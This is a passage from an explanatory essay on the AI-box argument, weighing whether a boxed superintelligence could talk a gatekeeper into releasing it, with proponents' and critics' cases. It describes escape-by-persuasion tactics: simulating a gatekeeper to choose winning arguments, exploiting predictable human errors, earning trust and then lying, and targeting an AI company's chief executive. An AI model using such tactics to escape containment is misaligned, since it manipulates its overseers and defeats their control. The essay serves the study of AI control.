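# Objections to the argument that a boxed superintelligence would talk its way out

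## The argument and the three claims it can make

A boxed AI is an artificial intelligence with no contact with the outside world except a narrow channel, usually text, to a few selected people. The box is a proposed safeguard against superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, possibly including persuasion. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, the safeguard would fail even if the AI had no technical way to escape, because a superintelligence could talk one of those people into letting it out. Critics reply that people are harder to persuade than this, and that the evidence offered so far is weak. The two sides often discuss different versions of the argument.

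### Why anyone would box an AI

Someone who builds a superintelligence wants answers from it, such as how to cure a cancer or how to make a machine that no human engineer could design. Answers are only words, so it seems possible to get them without giving the AI any power to act. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom use the term "Oracle AI" for a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions.

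Bostrom, a philosopher, counts boxing among the methods that limit what an AI can do, as opposed to those that shape its goals. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) summarizes his definition as physical or informational containment that limits the AI's sensors and actuators. In his summary of Bostrom for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher explains that physical containment means removing things like robot arms and also blocking radio, since a computer might produce radio waves by moving electrons around inside its processors. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that stops such waves, might be enough. Informational containment restricts communication with the AI. At the extreme, the AI may only answer yes or no through a teletype.

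Engineers can keep tightening both, but somebody still has to read the AI's output if it is to be of any use. On the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the page *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* describes the extreme case, in which the builders bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. Such an AI is safe but useless, because nobody can read what it produces.

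A boxed AI usually has a gatekeeper, a person who talks with it and has the power to release it. One purpose of a box is to let people watch an AI until they know whether they can trust it with more, which only makes sense if they can later open the box. The argument focuses on the gatekeeper rather than the hardware because the gatekeeper can open the box and has reasons to do so (the AI might save dying patients, for example), and because no one can inspect a person for flaws as an engineer inspects a circuit.

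Release means that a gatekeeper knowingly gives the AI access that the box is meant to deny it. This definition deliberately excludes cases where the AI breaks through the software or simply tricks the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky's 2002 rules for testing the argument also exclude trickery, such as getting the gatekeeper to type "You are out" in answer to some other question, or to accept the blueprint of a tiny factory that the AI could use to escape. Such escapes may well be easier than persuading the gatekeeper, and they can happen even when the gatekeeper remains determined to keep the AI in the box.

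### Where the argument came from

Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge disagreed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. At that ratio, a master who takes an hour to consider a request gives the prisoner more than a century to prepare the next one. Vinge's prisoner gets out by offering "helpful advice" that happens to set him free. Because the masters never decide to let him go, the story supports the case against boxes in general more than the claim that a superintelligence would persuade someone to release it.

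Yudkowsky's 2002 page focuses on persuasion. It opens with a dialogue in which one speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single line to the programmers, and the other answers that an AI smarter than any human would simply convince them to open it: "Humans are not secure." Yudkowsky supported this with AI-box games, role-plays in which one human plays the AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. The philosopher David Chalmers at first favoured boxing. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of his talk, says he recommended simulated worlds as the safest place to grow a superintelligence, provided they contain no "red pills", meaning anything that would let an inhabitant out. By 2010 he had concluded that a truly leakproof world was unattainable, because people must at least observe it to benefit from it, and a superintelligence that understood human psychology could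 work out what to show or tell them. He still thought the method worth using on early, weaker systems. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the point to a general audience in 2014. Reason's review, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, quoted its line "Human beings are not secure systems", which is close to Yudkowsky's 2002 wording.

### Four premises

Set out in steps, the argument needs four things to be true.

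1. The AI wants release.
2. It can talk to someone able to grant it.
3. Some sequence of messages that fits the channel would move that person to grant it.
4. A superintelligence could find that sequence.

An AI "wants" release in the sense of (1) if release would help it reach its goals, whether or not it feels anything. Even a system built only to answer questions well might do better with more computing power, or with some control over which questions people ask it. Critics who doubt the AI's powers of persuasion mostly don't dispute this premise, and Chalmers's own conclusion is conditional: *if* a superintelligence wants to escape, it almost certainly will.

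In (2), being "able" to let the AI out does not imply having the right to do so. Yudkowsky remarked that a night janitor with a cellphone may be physically able to connect an AI to the outside world without having any right to. His rules gave the gatekeeper both the ability and the right, and left the decision to that one person. A real laboratory could arrange things differently. The premise also assumes more than it needs to, since the AI might not have to talk at all. Chalmers pointed out that an AI that knew something about our world and knew that people were watching could behave in whatever way would lead them to open the box.

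Most of the disagreement is over (3) and (4), which people often confuse. Premise (3) is that certain messages exist, and premise (4) is that the AI can find them. (Strictly, (3) requires a plan rather than a fixed script, because the AI's next message depends on the gatekeeper's reply.) The first can be true without the second. When someone forgets a password, some string of characters certainly opens the account, but the owner may never find it. The first can also be false however capable the AI is, just as the world's best locksmith cannot open a blank wall because it has no lock.

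The number of things an AI could say does not establish (3). With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 different messages of only a hundred characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but it is still possible that none of them would work. Even an infinite set can lack a particular member, as the set of even numbers lacks 3. The number of possible messages does show how hard (4) is. The AI cannot try them one by one, because each attempt uses up the gatekeeper's patience and may put the gatekeeper on guard. It has to know beforehand, or nearly, what will work on this person, which is why proponents emphasize a superintelligence's ability to model individual people.

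Yudkowsky's dialogue shows how easy it is to confuse the two premises. The sceptic in it says that he cannot imagine anything, even from a superhuman mind, that would change his decision. One person's failure to think of such a message tells us a little about how hard these messages are for humans to find, and almost nothing about whether any exist. His opponent replies that the AI thinks faster and better than a human, which is a fair reason to believe (4) but no reason to believe (3). Chalmers's appeal to the reverse engineering of human psychology has the same gap. A perfect model of a gatekeeper would reveal which words lead to release, if any do, but it might instead reveal that the gatekeeper would refuse whatever happened.

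The two premises also call for different evidence. A single success proves (3) for the person concerned, in the circumstances of the test, but no run of failures can disprove it, because the failed attempts are a tiny fraction of the possible ones and a better persuader might have tried something else. A critic who wants to deny (3) therefore needs to explain, from how people work, why a settled refusal does not depend on what the other party says. A proponent, however, cannot blame every failure on a lack of skill, because then nothing could count against the premise.

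### Strong, middle and weak

The same four premises can carry claims of very different size, depending on how many gatekeepers (3) and (4) are supposed to hold for.

The strong claim is that a superintelligence could talk any gatekeeper into releasing it, whatever the precautions. This requires (3) and (4) to be true of everybody, under every arrangement of shifts, rules and training, so one person who would hold out forever would refute it. The second speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue makes this claim when he says that it does not matter how much security surrounds the box. Two lines later he makes a weaker claim, that the AI can "probably" take over a human mind.

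The middle claim is that, given enough time and enough gatekeepers, a superintelligence would probably persuade one whose consent is enough to release it. This can be true even if most gatekeepers can't be persuaded. But if no single person's consent is enough, persuading one person won't release the AI. Bostrom's view, as Reason reports it, is that the AI would get out eventually, which is closer to this claim than to the strong one.

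The weak claim is that a superintelligence would be more persuasive than the best humans, so people who can resist other humans may not be able to resist it. Hal Finney, a programmer who followed the early AI-box games, reasoned in a mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky (2002) that if a human could change a firmly committed person's mind in an evening, a superintelligence should be far more able to do so. This is the easiest of the three claims to believe, but it is also the least useful to a proponent on its own, because an AI could be twice as persuasive as the best salesman and still fail to persuade someone who keeps typing "no".

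Suppose that a superintelligence spends a week talking to each of a hundred trained gatekeepers and persuades two to release it, and that the best human con artist also persuades two out of a hundred similar gatekeepers. This result counts heavily against the strong claim, since ninety-eight people held out, and its defenders can only reply that a week was too short. It strongly supports the middle claim if any of the hundred could have opened the box alone. It doesn't support the weak claim, because the AI did no better than the con artist. If the con artist had instead failed with all hundred, the result would support the weak claim, and the evidence on the other two would be unchanged.

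A laboratory deciding whether to rely on a box should care most about the middle claim. It has a problem even if some gatekeepers can't be corrupted, and it matters little whether the AI that got out was more eloquent than a human.

A fourth claim is not about persuasion. *If Anyone Builds It* says that readers often take its argument to be that a smart enough AI could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. It considers this likely true, but its main point is different. Suppose the AI may talk only to a woman called Alice, and is to produce some miraculous technology through her. Alice will have to carry out many steps that she does not understand, so the AI can act in the world through her even if she never considers releasing it. If this is right, the box would still be dangerous to use even if a critic completely defeated the persuasion argument. But Alice's situation does not support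 the idea that she could be talked into opening the box.

### Which premise each objection attacks

Four of the objections challenge (3). One is that people check whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning before they believe what they hear, so for a suspicious enough listener the winning messages may not exist. Another is that text is too limited a medium, which disputes the words "that fits the channel". Those who would train gatekeepers to refuse hope to produce a person for whom (3) is false. The fourth objection is that the best human persuaders are already near the limit of what words can do, which would also limit which messages exist.

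People who doubt that an AI can learn enough about a stranger from typed conversation, or who think such knowledge would add little to its persuasiveness, dispute premise (4). Requiring several gatekeepers to agree undermines (2), because no one can then release the AI alone. Rotating the gatekeepers makes (4) harder to satisfy, because the AI must begin again with each new person. The objection that AI-box games are weak evidence removes one of the supports for (3), and with it Finney's argument for the weak claim, but it does not deny any premise.

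Two other objections do not dispute the four premises. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, records the reviewer Brian Clegg's complaint that Bostrom gave too little thought to pulling the plug, if need be by shutting down the power station. This disputes what follows from the premises, though somebody would still have to decide to pull the plug, and the AI may have been talking to that person too. *If Anyone Builds It* says that AI companies now connect their systems to the internet as fast as they can, which makes a debate about gatekeepers seem quaint. That bears on whether anyone will build the box, not on whether it would hold. A third objection, that the argument proves too much, applies to (3) and (4) together when a proponent asserts them of every person and every precaution. If the right words could persuade anyone to let the AI out, it is hard to see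 what they could not persuade people to do.

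## The case that a superintelligence could talk its way out

In Yudkowsky's 2002 dialogue, a sceptic says that he could simply refuse to open the box, and the other speaker answers, "It would make you want to let it out." Proponents expect the gatekeeper to come to believe that opening the box is right and to do it gladly, rather than give in from exhaustion. They expect this partly because of how well a superintelligence would understand people, and partly because of how many chances it would get.

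### Modelling the gatekeeper

People are poor judges of what would change their own minds. Many parents once swore they would never have children, and few could have said then what would make them reconsider. Suppose a gatekeeper called Tom talks with a superintelligence every working day. It learns from his typing that he prides himself on being fair, that his sister has cancer, and that he thinks his manager is a coward. It only needs to persuade Tom, not the average person, and it might know what would persuade him before he does.

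A comment under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post about how little extra persuasive skill an AI would need, describes how an AI could search for a winning argument. With a good enough simulation of a person, it could test many arguments on the simulation and keep those that do best. The real person would see only the best one, so the failures would not hurt the AI's chances. This is proponents' most direct answer to the problem that every failed attempt puts a gatekeeper on guard.

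But no simulation is perfect, so an AI that picks the best of a thousand arguments will tend to pick one whose persuasiveness the simulation overestimates. That argument will do worse with Tom than it did with the simulated Tom. How much worse depends on how much a person's typing reveals about them, which researchers can measure.

Proponents also have reasons to think that human minds have weaknesses an AI could exploit. In *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, writes that people who rate an AI's answers make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". His concern is training, but the point also applies to a boxed AI, because a manipulator can exploit predictable errors far more easily than random ones. He also lists hypnosis, psychosis, mania, optical illusions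 and afterimages, which nobody would have predicted from ordinary dealings with other people.

On this view, a sceptic's failure to imagine the winning argument is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our heads or predict sharply what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice. In the stronger version, the agent also knows facts that we don't, so we wouldn't recognize its plan as a good one even if we saw it. His example is a sketch of an air conditioner, shown to someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. *Strong uncontainability*, a reference page on the same idea, adds that a medieval person who hit on the exact blueprint by luck still wouldn't expect it to work without knowing how pressure relates to temperature.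 If there are similar facts about human minds that we don't know, a gatekeeper could read the whole winning conversation in advance and still not expect any of it to persuade them.

A perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy, because the game is small enough for a person to master. *Rich domain* describes the opposite case, where the possibilities are too many and too irregular for us to search, and what we know of the subject doesn't let us rule outcomes out. It ranks the human brain as richer than chess and go but less rich than the internet. *Advanced agent properties*, a page on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky published much of this work, states flatly that human psychology is a rich domain. *AGI Ruin* uses the same contrast with tic-tac-toe to conclude that boxing can only work on relatively weak systems.

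But a limit may exist even if nobody knows of one. Chemists know that no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, however clever the chemist, and *Strong uncontainability* offers this as an example for the other side. Psychologists have no such law about refusal, so nobody can prove that Tom would hold out, but nobody can prove that he would give way either. Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist, proved that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a smarter system will do to reach its goals, but an unpredictable method may still fail. A novice can safely predict that a chess program will win, without knowing how, because such programs have beaten people for decades, but no superintelligence has a record against gatekeepers. Even the best chess program also can't win from every position, since it can't checkmate anyone with only a king.

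The dispute depends partly on whether refusing is like tic-tac-toe, where a simple strategy guarantees a draw against any opponent. "Keep typing no" is simpler still, and a child could follow it. Proponents answer that Tom has to follow it with his brain, which the AI is trying to influence, whereas a tic-tac-toe opponent doesn't make a player stop wanting to draw. Critics point out that Stephen Hawking could not have reasoned a cat into its carrier, and think that talk likewise cannot change some people's resolve.

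Yudkowsky used this argument to support the strong claim, but it shows only that the weak claim is likely, since a persuader who understands people better should be at least a little better at persuading them. Nobody can rule out the strong claim, but this argument doesn't establish it. Even the advantage from knowing the individual may be modest for a while. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) suggests that the persuasive power of near-future systems will probably come less from personalization than from training and prompting methods that make a model draw on more information. It also mentions influential theories that place hard psychological limits on how far people will change their views.

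### Adding up the great persuaders

Another argument relies only on persuasive abilities that people have already shown. Some cult leaders have talked followers into giving up their families and savings. Good salespeople sell things to customers who came in only to look, and a few politicians have won over people who came to their rallies to jeer. Each of them fails with most people, but they don't all fail with the same people. A woman who laughs at the preacher may hand her pension to a charming investor. Proponents conclude that a persuader who had all these abilities, and could tell which ones suited each person, would sway most people.

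Whether "most" follows depends on how much the persuaders' audiences overlap. Suppose there are twenty great persuaders, each of whom could sway one person in ten. If susceptibility to each is independent, the share of people who resist all twenty is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the combined persuader sways about 88%. If all twenty sway the same gullible tenth of the population, the combined persuader sways only 10%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and we can't work it out from a list of famous persuaders. The overlap matters for a box because a laboratory would try not to hire people from the gullible tenth.

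The abilities may also not combine. Some of the comments under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* raise this difficulty using the examples of Charles Manson and Daryl Davis. Manson used drugs and power games on his followers, who murdered for him. Davis, a Black musician, got people to leave the Ku Klux Klan, and according to the commenter he did it more by inducing something like cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash) than by rational argument. A Klansman who has made friends with Davis has to reconcile that friendship with his beliefs, which he wouldn't have to do if a stranger said the same things to him. The commenter adds that words that work for a big, frightening man are probably different from words that work for a child, or for something the listener believes is an AI.

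So it doesn't follow that one speaker limited to text could have all these abilities, because some of them don't come from words. Presence transfers worst, since a boxed AI can't stand over Tom or seat him among two hundred people who already believe. Status transfers in part. The AI holds no office and can't reward him now, but it may be by far the most capable adviser in the building, and Tom will know it. It can also build a shared history with him by working with him for a year.

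Some of the abilities also interfere with each other. If the AI tries to frighten a gatekeeper on Monday, he won't take it for a friend on Tuesday. The AI can try a different approach with each gatekeeper, but each one will remember what it has already tried on him, so it must choose well early on. The argument that the AI can persuade in many ways therefore depends on the argument that it can model the gatekeeper well enough to choose among them, which proponents often present as a separate reason.

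Defenders of the argument can fairly answer that a superintelligence limited to text would still have advantages that no human persuader has had. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* observes that it is much easier to win people over to a god who actually answers prayers than to one who doesn't. Another commenter asks why the AI should be limited to words, when current systems can make images, video and sound, and suggests that it could take a shortcut by persuading a charismatic person to help. A strict text channel would block the images, video and sound, and the shortcut works only if a charismatic person is at the other end of the channel.

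Commenters also disagree about how much more persuasive than the best humans an AI could be. One argues that persuading others has long affected human reproduction, so evolution has probably honed it far more than mathematics, which would leave less room for improvement. The same commenter is less sure of this because language models already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court. Experimental evidence suggests there is some room. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that frontier AI was more persuasive in typed conversation than human experts, despite the experts' preparation and incentives. The study acknowledges that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than those experts, and the argument from variety relies on such people.

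If the argument works, it supports the middle claim, but it can't support the strong one. Adding up human abilities only shows that a superintelligence could sway people whom some human could have swayed, which excludes a gatekeeper who would have resisted every persuader in history.

### A small edge and plenty of time

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, draws on computer science to argue that AI will far exceed human persuasive ability within our lifetimes. It also argues that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. The first conclusion would satisfy the weak claim by a large margin, and the second is a reason to worry about how the AI would use its skill.

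The paper's main concern is what happens to our reasons for believing things. Normally, if Tom finds an argument convincing and can't see a flaw in it, he has some reason to accept its conclusion. He loses that reason once he knows that the speaker could have made the opposite conclusion sound just as good, even though he has learned nothing against the conclusion. Philosophers call such knowledge an undercutting defeater. The paper considers this effect harmful because it would undermine good arguments along with bad ones, but it also protects a gatekeeper by giving him a principled reason to ignore an argument he can't answer. However, the paper also warns of more motivated reasoning, to which a gatekeeper is vulnerable. If Tom already longs to release the AI for his sister's sake, it can keep giving him respectable reasons to do so.

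*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could succeed with persuasion only slightly better than a human's. It considers an AI that tries to gain power over a country through human proxies. Dictators have taken over countries before, so a human can do it. The post answers the objection that they were lucky by pointing out that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and that an AI could wait too. The AI could also back many proxies at once and concentrate on those who made progress.

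Suppose the best human has a 1% chance of persuading any given gatekeeper to open the box, and the AI has a 2% chance. After a hundred gatekeepers, the human has a 63% chance of having persuaded at least one, and the AI has an 87% chance. Most of this comes from the number of attempts, since even the human will probably get out. With three gatekeepers, the AI's chance drops to about 6%. The calculation also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which is more realistic for a hundred people than for a hundred conversations with one person, who may be someone who would never agree.

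The AI in the post can talk to close to a billion people through its chat interface. A boxed AI could talk to only a handful, since limiting contact is much of the point of a box. The argument from a modest edge therefore supports the middle claim best when the AI is barely boxed. The post suggests getting around this by targeting the head of an AI company. According to the post, such people would probably be easier to persuade than most, because their optimism about AI got them where they are and because everyone is biased towards what they helped to make. Persuading one chief executive who can order the box opened would help the AI more than persuading many junior gatekeepers.

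Given time, an AI could also build trust. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from 2026, tells a story about a politician who ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill. The state spends $40 million on emergency repairs, and the AI spends hours helping to limit the damage. After that, the politician listens. Later the AI reports that a longtime adviser is secretly disloyal. This is a lie, but the AI tells it in the same helpful tone it used for many surprising things that turned out to be true. The post claims that an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", but expressly doesn't claim that it could convince people that 1+1=3. This is again closest to the middle claim.

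After a year of good advice, releasing a boxed AI might count as only slightly crazy. The laboratory meant to open the box one day anyway, so a request for a little more access wouldn't seem absurd. But half of the pressure on the politician comes from other sources. His chief of staff has doubts about the adviser, a think tank has published a damning report, and constituents are writing in. The AI helped bring all of this about, whereas a boxed AI would have to rely on its own record and the evidence it chose to present.

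One critic, in a comment under *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, objects that the story is about people's temptation to defer to a very competent adviser, not about persuasion. This is a good point, but a gatekeeper who knowingly grants access because the AI has always been right has still released it. If anything, deference is harder to defend against, because teaching Tom to spot manipulation won't help him against an adviser whose advice has always been excellent.

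In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects that much stronger models that knew people's daily lives and could influence them over months or years could probably brainwash "many (most?) people" into any ideology. That ability would be enough for the middle claim, though not the strong one. But he is writing about rulers who turn AI on their own citizens, which requires an AI with far more access than a box allows. *AI Boxing*, a summary page on the forum LessWrong, also stops short of the strong claim, since it describes a superintelligence persuading "someone", most likely the human liaison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* leaves to future experiments the question of whether persuasion builds up over many conversations.

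### Any useful channel

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can use any channel through which it affects the world for purposes its makers dislike, so they would not rest their case on Tom's weakness. Their example is Alice, who builds something she doesn't understand. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare checking a superintelligence's invention to understanding a machine built by aliens who have a strong incentive to trick us.

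This argument is convincing for inventions that people must build without understanding them, but less so for answers they can check without trusting the source. If an AI produces a proof and a simple program verifies every step, the theorem is true whatever the AI wanted. *AGI Ruin* anticipates this reply and denies that any output is both checkable by humans and powerful enough to save the world. That may be right, but it is a narrower claim than saying a safe AI is useless, because much useful work falls short of saving the world.

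The two authors' first answer to whether developers could keep an AI in a box is "They won't." An AI that can read a customer's email and browse the web earns more money than one that can't, and a company that held back would lose ground to a more reckless one. Smaller firms and hobbyists connect each new model to every tool they can find. The two authors acknowledge on the same page that AIs don't get internet access during training, although the computers they train on are online. So their answer applies better to products than to unreleased models, and a laboratory could still isolate a new system for months before selling it.

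Companies have given AI systems more and more access because it is profitable, without any AI persuading them to. This suggests that many gatekeepers would not be very determined to keep the box closed. A gatekeeper at such a company would have colleagues, and perhaps an employer, who already wanted it open, and the AI would only have to agree with them.

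## The case that people resist persuasion however clever the speaker

People who think some gatekeepers would never open the box usually argue that the listener sets the limit on persuasion, so the right words might not exist. A better speaker gets closer to that limit but can't pass it, just as a better driver can't make a car go faster than its engine allows.

### Why people check what they hear

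Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, start from a conflict of interest: listeners want true information, while speakers want to produce some effect in listeners and do best by saying whatever produces it, true or false. People can't protect themselves by refusing to listen, because they depend on others for much of what they know. Sperber and colleagues argue that people therefore have mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance. Some check whether speakers are competent and well-meaning before the listener believes what they say, and others check the message against what the listener already believes.

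People do most of this without noticing. Someone walking down a crowded street trusts strangers not to walk into him, but he also watches where they are going, and watches more closely if one is staggering.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who helped write that paper, gave the evolutionary reason in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening did more harm than good, and listeners would evolve to stop listening. Even enemies can communicate when the signal is hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot in front of wild dogs to show that they could outrun them, and the dogs can rely on this signal because a sick or lame gazelle can't produce it.

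Small children already do some of this checking. Three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and who have been right before. But the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to have found that adults believe first and check later. His team showed people sentences supposedly defining Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna was. Other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter to the listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. A gatekeeper also has good reason to care whether an AI's claims are true.

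If people check what they hear, mass persuasion should mostly fail. An advertisement comes from a stranger who plainly wants money, and the viewer can't question it or ask for evidence. Mercier's paper *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* concludes that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising nearly always fail to persuade people. He told 80,000 Hours that fake news makes up 2 or 3% of what circulates on social networks, and that its readers are mostly political extremists who already agreed with it.

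Critics can reasonably argue that a superintelligence would pass a listener's check for competence better than any human, but should fail the check for good intentions. The gatekeeper knows that it may want to get out, and that the laboratory built a box because nobody yet trusts it. More intelligence doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since a cleverer speaker with doubtful motives is more dangerous to believe.

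### Why vigilance might not protect a gatekeeper

Mercier's theory has exceptions, and they apply rather well to a gatekeeper. In the same paper he says that people do change their minds when a source has earned their trust or offers good arguments. He told 80,000 Hours that most people get certain laboratory puzzles wrong while feeling sure they are right, yet a good argument changes their minds quite easily. A gatekeeper like Tom can question the AI and hear its answers, so his situation is more like a conversation with a colleague, where Mercier thinks people are mostly rational, than like an advertisement.

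The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked Mercier about a "silver-tongued" AI that writes more persuasively than any human. Mercier answered that people give most issues little attention, which limits what brilliant writing can do. This is a sensible answer about public opinion, but it applies less to Tom, whose job requires close attention. Mercier also said that he doesn't know much about language models.

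Sperber and colleagues report that people struggle to detect a lie from a speaker's behaviour, even with training and even when the liar is three years old. A text channel removes those behavioural signs, so Tom would have to judge the AI's intentions from its possible motives and its record. The AI in the story of the politician had an excellent record until it lied.

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that chatbots may get past people's vigilance without lying. Fluency on a difficult subject usually means that a person has thought about it, and kindness and attention also take a person some effort. A chatbot produces all three with almost no effort, so they are much less informative to the listener, though they look the same. It also has no visible stake in being believed, whereas a salesman's obvious stake normally makes people suspicious. Maynard thinks that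 vigilant people look for reasons to doubt a message and accept it if they find none. He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable.

This hypothesis is about ordinary chatbots, and Maynard leaves out deliberate manipulation. It applies less to a gatekeeper, because the box itself is a reason to doubt the AI. But Tom may forget that doubt. By his two-hundredth working day, he will probably think of the AI as the thing that fixed his spreadsheet, unless somebody keeps reminding him why it is in a box.

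People can also check what they hear and still miss a lot of deception. The reviewer in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that people check what they hear, but is much less convinced that deception seldom works. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

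### Stephen Hawking's cat

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, argued that even an enormous advantage in intelligence may give no control at all. In a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), he asked how Stephen Hawking would get his cat into a cat carrier. Hawking could imagine what the cat would do and think of ways to persuade it. He could even give up physics and spend his career on feline motivation. If the cat didn't want to go in, he still couldn't talk it in. Cegłowski knew that this might sound like a cheap shot at a disabled man, and replied that an AI on a server would have no body either, so it too would have to get what it wants by talking. (Einstein, whom he describes as burly, could have grabbed the cat, but then his intelligence would have had nothing to do with it.)

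Cegłowski adds that when the gap in intelligence is big enough, the cleverer being may be unable to "think like a human", just as we can't think like a cat. If so, the AI may understand its listener badly. This is a separate argument from the carrier example, which suggests that the winning message may not exist, however well the AI understands its listener. Proponents tend to assume that more intelligence always means a better model of people, and Cegłowski is right that they need to argue for that assumption.

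*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017, first argues that nobody needs force to move a cat if they have time to train it with rewards. Its more important point is that "humans aren't cats". People cooperate far more than cats do and often act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, which makes them easier to persuade, hire or blackmail through text or speech alone. The reply also says that an AI with an internet connection could pay someone to put the cat in the carrier, but that doesn't help an AI in a box.

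The reply does defeat the analogy. A cat has no idea what a carrier is for. If Hawking could have explained that the vet would cure the pain in its ear, the cat might have walked in by itself. People can understand an explanation like that and act on it, so we can infer very little about Tom's stubbornness from the cat's.

But MIRI only shows that people are easier to persuade than cats. The ability to follow abstract reasons also helps the gatekeeper resist. Tom can understand why the laboratory told him never to open the box, and he can remember it while the AI is giving him reasons to do the opposite. A cat can't understand such a warning, so it will follow a piece of chicken even though no argument would move it. MIRI's reply therefore makes it more plausible that some people would release the AI, but it doesn't show that everyone would.

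MIRI's reply to the cat argument doesn't address the worry that a large gap in intelligence makes it harder to model the other mind, but there is a fairly good answer to that worry. A vet can't think like a cat but can predict quite well when one is about to scratch, because she has seen many cats. An AI could learn about people from the huge amount they have written about themselves, a source that vets don't have for cats. It is less clear that this would help with a decision as unusual as releasing a superintelligence, since nobody has written about having made that decision.

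### How much room there is above the best humans

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They make the same prediction about forecasting events such as elections, particularly when AI is compared with teams of trained people using simple automated tools.

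Some skeptics argue that AI beats humans at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, where people are weak, and that few real-world tasks are like that. In many other tasks, they think, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and people are already close to the best possible result. They also object that tests of AI persuasion require too little of people. In one of their examples, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others had to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. Someone who agrees with a chatbot when little is at stake may still refuse to do anything dangerous for it.

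The complaint about the tests is fair, and it also matters for interpreting newer results. Frontier AI has since proved more persuasive than human experts in typed conversation, but this is evidence against the prediction that people will resist a clever speaker only to the extent that the people it persuaded had something to lose.

The argument about chance works much better for elections than for persuasion. An election depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, which nobody can read about. A gatekeeper's decision depends largely on what he already believes and wants, and a better persuader might find that out. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly assert, rather than show, that humans are near the limit of persuasive ability. They also admit they aren't sure how much to allow for people's limited patience. This could matter a great deal with a boxed AI, because no human con artist can spend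 every working day for a year on one gatekeeper without getting bored or needing to be paid.

If they are right anyway, their prediction would rule out much of the weak claim but do little against the middle claim, which requires only one gatekeeper to give in. Trained humans do sometimes talk people out of their savings. Tom also may not see release as a sacrifice. If he believes that the AI will cure his sister, he will see opening the box as the best thing he could do for himself and his family.

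Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, raises similar doubts with less confidence in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She asks how much "headroom" there is for improvement above human performance. Forks, for example, have very little because they are already about as good as they can be. She describes a possible world in which nobody can manipulate human behaviour much further than people already have, and in which people soon learn to resist better advertisements. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, though she doesn't find this obvious.

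She also doubts that intelligence beats every other advantage. By her rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and politicians are only slightly cleverer than their voters. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty matter too, and an AI may have none of them. This is a useful correction, but differences between humans may be a poor guide to an intelligence far outside the human range. Her point about advertisements also assumes that people who fall for one can learn to ignore the next, whereas a gatekeeper who falls for the AI's argument has already let it out.

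In another of her imagined worlds, AIs are very persuasive and claim to be a suffering, oppressed minority, so people are constantly at risk of handing them power. People hold back mainly because everybody knows the AIs want power for pointless ends. This is another case of epistemic vigilance, which protects people only as long as they remember what they know about the speaker.

### Advisers who are heard and overruled

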